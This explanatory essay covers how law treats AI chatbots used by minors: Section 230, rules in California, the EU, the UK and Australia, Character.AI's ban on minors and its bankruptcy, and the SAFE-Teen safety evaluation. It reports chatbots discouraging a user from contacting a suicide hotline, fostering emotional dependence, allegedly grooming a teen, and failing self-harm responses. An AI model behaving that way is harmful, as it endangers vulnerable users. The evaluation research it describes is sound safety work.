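Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts a cruel comment under Ella's photo, she generally can't sue the platform for publishing it. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped create or develop.

For most conversations, a company would have a weak case if it argued that its chatbot only rearranges material from its training data in response to a user's prompt, so other people provided the information. When an assistant writes "Your parents don't understand you like I do", nobody else wrote that sentence. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said they don't think it covers generative AI.

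The case is closer when an assistant in a search bar quotes a website word for word, because the website's author supplied the text. User-made characters fall in between. A stranger wrote the persona for Ella's sarcastic older brother character, but the platform's model generates his replies. If the persona included an instruction to isolate users from their parents, the platform might deny responsibility for it but would find it harder to deny responsibility for the messages that followed.

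Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. The Third Circuit ruled in 2024 that it didn't protect TikTok's recommendations to a child, because they were the company's own expression. The Fourth Circuit reached a different result in a 2025 case against Meta. A platform that promotes a harmful character may therefore face different rules in different states.

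The free-speech defence can weaken the Section 230 defence, which covers only content provided by someone else. If a company claims its chatbot's replies as its own protected speech, a plaintiff can argue that no one else provided them. Even a successful Section 230 defence wouldn't exempt a company from every chatbot law, because a lawsuit over a missing crisis protocol or an unlawful notification concerns the company's own conduct, regardless of who wrote the content.

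### One assistant in three places

Suppose Ella's social network offers the same assistant in its search bar, direct messages and group chats. The assistant remembers conversations, and people can confide in it. The table shows which rules would apply to the assistant if Ella lived in California after July 2027, in the EU, or in Britain under the Online Safety Act without the change announced in February 2026.

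| Surface | California | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Adam's Law, if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot | Platform duty to minors and AI disclosure | Search duties, if it searches several websites or databases |
| Direct messages | The fullest protection under Adam's Law | AI disclosure, but the platform duty is less certain | Little, unless it searches the web or can generate pornography |
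| Group chat | AI notices for Ella, with other duties unclear when an adult asks | AI disclosure, but the platform duty covers few closed groups | Duties for what users share, but the assistant's own posts are less clear |

In the search bar, Ella asks how long a person can go without eating. California's exception for tools used "only" for productivity shouldn't apply, even if the company argues that a search tool is not a companion, because she confides in the same assistant elsewhere. The California law's protections, including its ban on encouraging disordered eating, would then cover the search bar too. In Britain, the Online Safety Act would cover the assistant because it searches the web.

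Suppose a teenage girl tells Instagram's AI assistant in a direct message that everyone would be better off without her. California requires the operator to refer her to crisis services and, if it judges the threat credible and imminent, to alert her parent or give her a direct route to a helpline. In Britain, the same conversation could fall outside the Online Safety Act if the assistant answered without searching the web. The EU's Digital Services Act gives Instagram a duty to minors as a platform, but it generally does not treat private messaging as publication, so a company could dispute how far that duty applies to direct messages.

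The law's largest gaps are in the group chat. When Ella's uncle asks for a dirty toast, the assistant is answering an adult, but Ella reads the reply too. Adam's Law requires an AI notice for minors who are "receiving content generated by" AI, which seems to include readers. Most of its other rules cover how the chatbot behaves towards a minor who uses it, and Ella may not count as a user when she reads a reply she didn't request. Her reading time probably doesn't count toward the two-hour limit on chatting either.

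Britain's Online Safety Act treats a chatbot's text differently depending on who posts it. If a user asks the assistant for a toast in a private chat and pastes it into a group chat, the Act treats it like any other message. If the assistant posts the toast in the group directly, no user has shared it, because the Act doesn't treat a bot as a user when the platform controls it.

The crisis rules can fail in the group as well. If Ella tells her family in the chat that she would be better off dead, and the assistant reads only messages addressed to it, it won't see hers and can't respond. Requiring it to monitor every family conversation would fix this but greatly reduce the family's privacy. Legislators could instead apply the content rules to everyone a reply reaches, and limit the crisis rules to messages the assistant receives.

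## Should minors be kept out, or given a different chatbot?

California lets a 14-year-old use a companion chatbot under strict rules. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest social platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, which also cuts them off from the chatbots inside. Others would bar minors only from companion chatbots, give them a restricted chatbot, or make one chatbot safe enough for everybody.

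### Four options and their supporters

Banning minors from the whole platform covers the most dangers. Ella, the fictional 14-year-old, would have no chatbot in her chat list, no AI images from strangers in her feed and no chatbot replies to her uncle's requests in a group chat. If her classmates have no accounts either, she also misses less, because the class chat has to move elsewhere. Australia's government takes this position. *Under pressure from Australia* (Smalley, 2026) reported that dozens of countries and the European Union have introduced similar bans or are working on them.

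A narrower ban would cover only companion chatbots. Its supporters could think that a 15-year-old benefits from asking an assistant about photosynthesis or contraception but is better off without a simulated boyfriend. Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use Character.AI, partly because adolescents test boundaries and act impulsively. Its testers saw some positive behaviour but no "exclusively beneficial" experience, though many human friendships would not meet that standard either.

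OpenAI and Meta offer teens a restricted version of their chatbots, and California's Adam's Law allows this. Most teens already use chatbots, so if a company doesn't design a version for them, many will end up using the adult one. A teen version lets them keep the homework help and a place to ask embarrassing questions, and gives them less reason to lie about their age.

A single version that is safe for everyone would need no age checks. It would protect Ella on her second account, as well as a lonely 45-year-old whom no teen setting covers. SB 243, California's current law, already takes this approach to suicide risk by requiring a crisis protocol that covers users of every age. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies, which could push them toward a single safe version if it covered adults too. But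 a single version that applied the same limits to every subject would have to refuse the novelist's request for a love scene.

### Character.AI before its ban

Character.AI has tried the narrower ban. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In 2025 it was expanding beyond chats with its users' public characters by adding feeds of AI-generated videos and storytelling features, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

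*We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) describes a large number of public characters devoted to suicide, often with profiles that advertised skill in preventing it. When reporters told one character that they wanted help from people, its replies discouraged them from contacting a real hotline.

Sewell Setzer III died in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and its financial backer, Google, alleging that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and had caused her son's death. Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that Character.AI settled several such lawsuits in 2026. The settlements did not determine whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

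### What the ban changed

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that minors would first be limited to two hours of chat a day, then less each week, and that the company planned to replace chat with videos, stories and streams featuring characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the decision, but that the planned age checks raised doubts.

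Character.AI could easily identify minors who gave their real age. Americans had created 21.6 million accounts by March 2025, 2.1 million of them with a stated age under 18, according to a notice that state attorneys general filed in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the notice. The states think the company probably recorded many other minors as adults, because it had no adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025. Minors who lied about their age may therefore have kept their characters when those who had given their real age lost access.

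The attorneys general also objected that users can get around the ban and that it doesn't cover Stories, one of the features minors can still use. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in, including TikTok videos in which they share their characters and funny conversations. Such videos can't show how many evade the ban. Pew found that 9% of American teens were using Character.AI weeks before the ban took effect, so repeating the same question would give a much better estimate.

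Age checks can also drive users away. One Reddit user whom Namvarpour and colleagues studied stopped using a platform after it asked for a face check, because they were afraid of hackers or of being identified. That user may have been a minor whom the check would have caught, or an adult who didn't want to upload a selfie.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its ban on minors is unlikely to be the main cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying 404 Media's reporting on the chief executive's court declaration, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. It was losing money long before it barred minors, so its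 failure isn't evidence that a companion service needs minors to survive.

The bankruptcy does show that a voluntary ban is fragile. The attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse it, and asked for age checks that rely on more than a typed birthday. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. But if Character.ai recorded a 15-year-old as an adult, her conversations could be part of the sale. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

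### Australia's under-16 law

Australia's law applied to ten platforms when it took effect: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. None of them is a stand-alone chatbot. The platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, and neither children nor parents face a penalty. Messaging services are exempt, so a 14-year-old who loses Snapchat, and My AI with it, may still have Meta AI in WhatsApp.

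Meta had blocked 1,536,000 accounts by 30 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026). Instagram accounted for 1,059,000 of them and Facebook for 477,000. Meta restricted just over 500,000 during the initial rollout, so about a million followed later. A child who lost three accounts would be counted three times, and the total excludes accounts that Meta missed.

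Surveys by the eSafety Commissioner, which enforces the law, are better evidence of evasion. The follow-up survey covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). The last row of the table is the difference between the first two rows and assumes every account holder had also used a platform recently.

| Australians aged 10 to 15 | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
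|---|---|---|
| Have an account on a covered platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Use a covered platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Use one without an account of their own | 33.5% | 39.4% |

Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points but use fell by only about four, so more children were using these platforms signed out or through someone else's account. A girl who watches videos signed out can't use My AI, but she also has no teen settings or parental supervision. If she borrows her adult brother's account, she may be able to use his chatbot.

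Most Australian under-16s who had social media accounts before the ban still had them in March or had opened new ones, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). eSafety blamed weak age checks and is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, which the government plans to double.

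The law's defenders can argue that three or four months is too short a trial. Account ownership fell significantly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). The law may also work better for children who are now nine than for 15-year-olds with hundreds of contacts, because not joining is easier than leaving. Platforms have continued to remove accounts since the survey, so the next survey may show a larger effect.

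### Did young Australians move to chatbots?

Early evidence doesn't show that Australia's social media ban has moved children to chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that eSafety found "no statistically significant change" in children's use of AI chatbots. Nearly 22% were on Pinterest, which the law doesn't cover, but that figure alone can't show how many went there because of the ban.

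The chatbot finding is reassuring but not conclusive. If one in five of the children who lost accounts had taken up a chatbot, use would have risen by only about two percentage points, which a survey of some 800 children could easily miss. Overall use could also stay flat while some children switched from My AI to a companion app with weaker safeguards. Since most children with accounts kept them or opened new ones, few had a reason to go elsewhere.

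Australia regulates companion services separately, so a teen who leaves Instagram for one should face an age check there too. In October 2025, the Australian regulator eSafety demanded information from four companion services and found that none had robust age verification. Character.AI then introduced age checks for Australians, Nomi promised to improve its age checks, and Chai put its chat behind a subscription. Chub AI withdrew from the country, so adults there lost access too.

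### The GUARD Act

US senators introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its ban. The bill would bar minors from AI companions and require strict age verification. AI CERTs described Character.AI's policy as complying in advance with this bill and SB 243. The GUARD Act was not in force in October 2026. That month, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) still described the company's limits on minors as voluntary.

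American legislators have so far made more progress on rules that let minors use chatbots under certain conditions, such as Adam's Law and the package the House passed in June 2026.

A ban on companion chatbots also has to define them. SB 243's definition covers every chatbot capable of sustaining a relationship, so a ban that used it could take ChatGPT and Meta AI away from teens who use them for homework. If the ban covered only products sold as companions, a teen could still ask an ordinary assistant to play her boyfriend. Banning certain behaviour, such as simulated romance with a minor, avoids this problem, but it means giving minors a restricted chatbot rather than keeping them out.

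### How much safer is a teen version?

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much safer a chatbot's replies become when it is told that the user is a teen. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 basic scenarios and 983 variants. A language model played teens aged 13 to 17 and talked with 18 chatbots, for up to 20 exchanges per conversation. Another model scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran the conversations with and without an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

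| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Poor response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The instruction made the chatbots much less likely to encourage dependence but no better at responding to self-harm or hints of suicide. When the simulated teen pushed back against a refusal, the default chatbots' failure rates on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

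Mock and colleagues used simulated teens, and they tested the models through developer interfaces, without the filters and crisis routing that a finished product may add. But the failures that the instruction didn't reduce are dangerous for adults too. Fixing them in the default version would protect adults, teens and the minors a company mistakes for adults. This is the best argument for making at least the crisis response the same for everyone.

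A finished teen product has also had problems. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI moves every user it identifies as a minor to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, hosted by Common Sense Media, draws on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. The product refused explicit sexual role-play, but no alerts arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents. The assessment also found that some protections got worse with the new teen mode.

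The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk and warned that it could give parents false confidence. A mother who sees "for Teens" in the name may reasonably check on her son less often. A ban can have the same effect, because a father who believes the law keeps his daughter off Snapchat may never ask about a second account. Broken alerts can also be fixed, and the institute asked OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT only until it can offer a safe version. Publishing how often each protection fails would give parents more reliable information than the name does.

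### When does a ban protect more teens?

Bans and teen versions both depend on age checks. Just after ChatGPT for Teens appeared, Koh (2026) argued in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* that such checks should be compulsory. Both policies become less effective as more minors pass as adults, because those minors get the adult chatbot. A ban gives minors a stronger reason to try to pass than a teen version does.

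An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 100 teens want to use a chatbot, and each has one conversation in which one safety criterion applies. The adult version fails the criterion 43.3% of the time and the teen version 24.9%, the rates reported in *SAFE-Teen*. Even with a teen version available, ten of the teens pass as adults.

| Invented case | Use the adult version | Use the teen version | Use neither | Expected failures |
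|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teen version | 10 | 90 | 0 | 27 |
| Ban that 40 teens evade | 40 | 0 | 60 | 17 |
| Ban that 80 teens evade | 80 | 0 | 20 | 35 |

The ban causes fewer failures than the teen version as long as no more than about 61 of the 100 teens evade it. In Australia, account ownership in March and April 2026 was still about 80% of its earlier level. If teens evaded a chatbot ban at that rate, a teen version would be safer, even with its present faults.

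The example leaves out the benefits that excluded teens lose and the possibility that some will move to a worse chatbot. It also counts all failures equally, although a poor reply about self-harm may matter more than a dozen overfriendly ones.

A ban also discourages minors from being honest about their age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) points out that users may reveal their age while chatting, which gives chatbots an opportunity to act on it. If the platform would move Ella to a teen version, she can mention her ninth-grade teacher and lose only some features. If it would close her account, she has a reason to hide her age even when she is asking for help with something serious.

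### Data that would favour one option

| Option | What it depends on most | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban from the whole platform | Keeping most minors out | Excluded teens sleep better or feel less lonely, and few move to riskier services |
| Ban from companions only | A workable definition of a companion | Teens who lose companions do no worse, and don't recreate them with assistants |
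| Teen version | Safeguards that work | Low failure rates in repeated outside tests, with few teens passing as adults |
| One version for everyone | Adults accepting its limits | Teens and adults are both safer, and adults rarely lose useful answers |

Researchers could test the effects of Australia's age limit fairly well by comparing teens a few months under 16 with teens a few months over, since the two groups are otherwise much alike. They could measure sleep, loneliness, chatbot use and whether the teens seek help. If many younger teens evaded the limit, the groups would differ less, which would hide some of the law's effect, so the study would also have to record who still had an account.

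To test whether banning minors from companion chatbots helps them, researchers could follow teens who lost access to Character.AI and ask them six months later what they did instead. Talking to friends more would be evidence for the ban, and moving to a sexual role-play app would be evidence against it. Recruiting from a list of former users would avoid relying on teens who were upset enough to post on Reddit.

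Platforms could also count how often the ban moved a teen from a restricted chatbot to an adult one. For example, when Snap discovers that a user in Australia with an adult account is 14, its records should show whether she had an account with teen settings before the law took effect.
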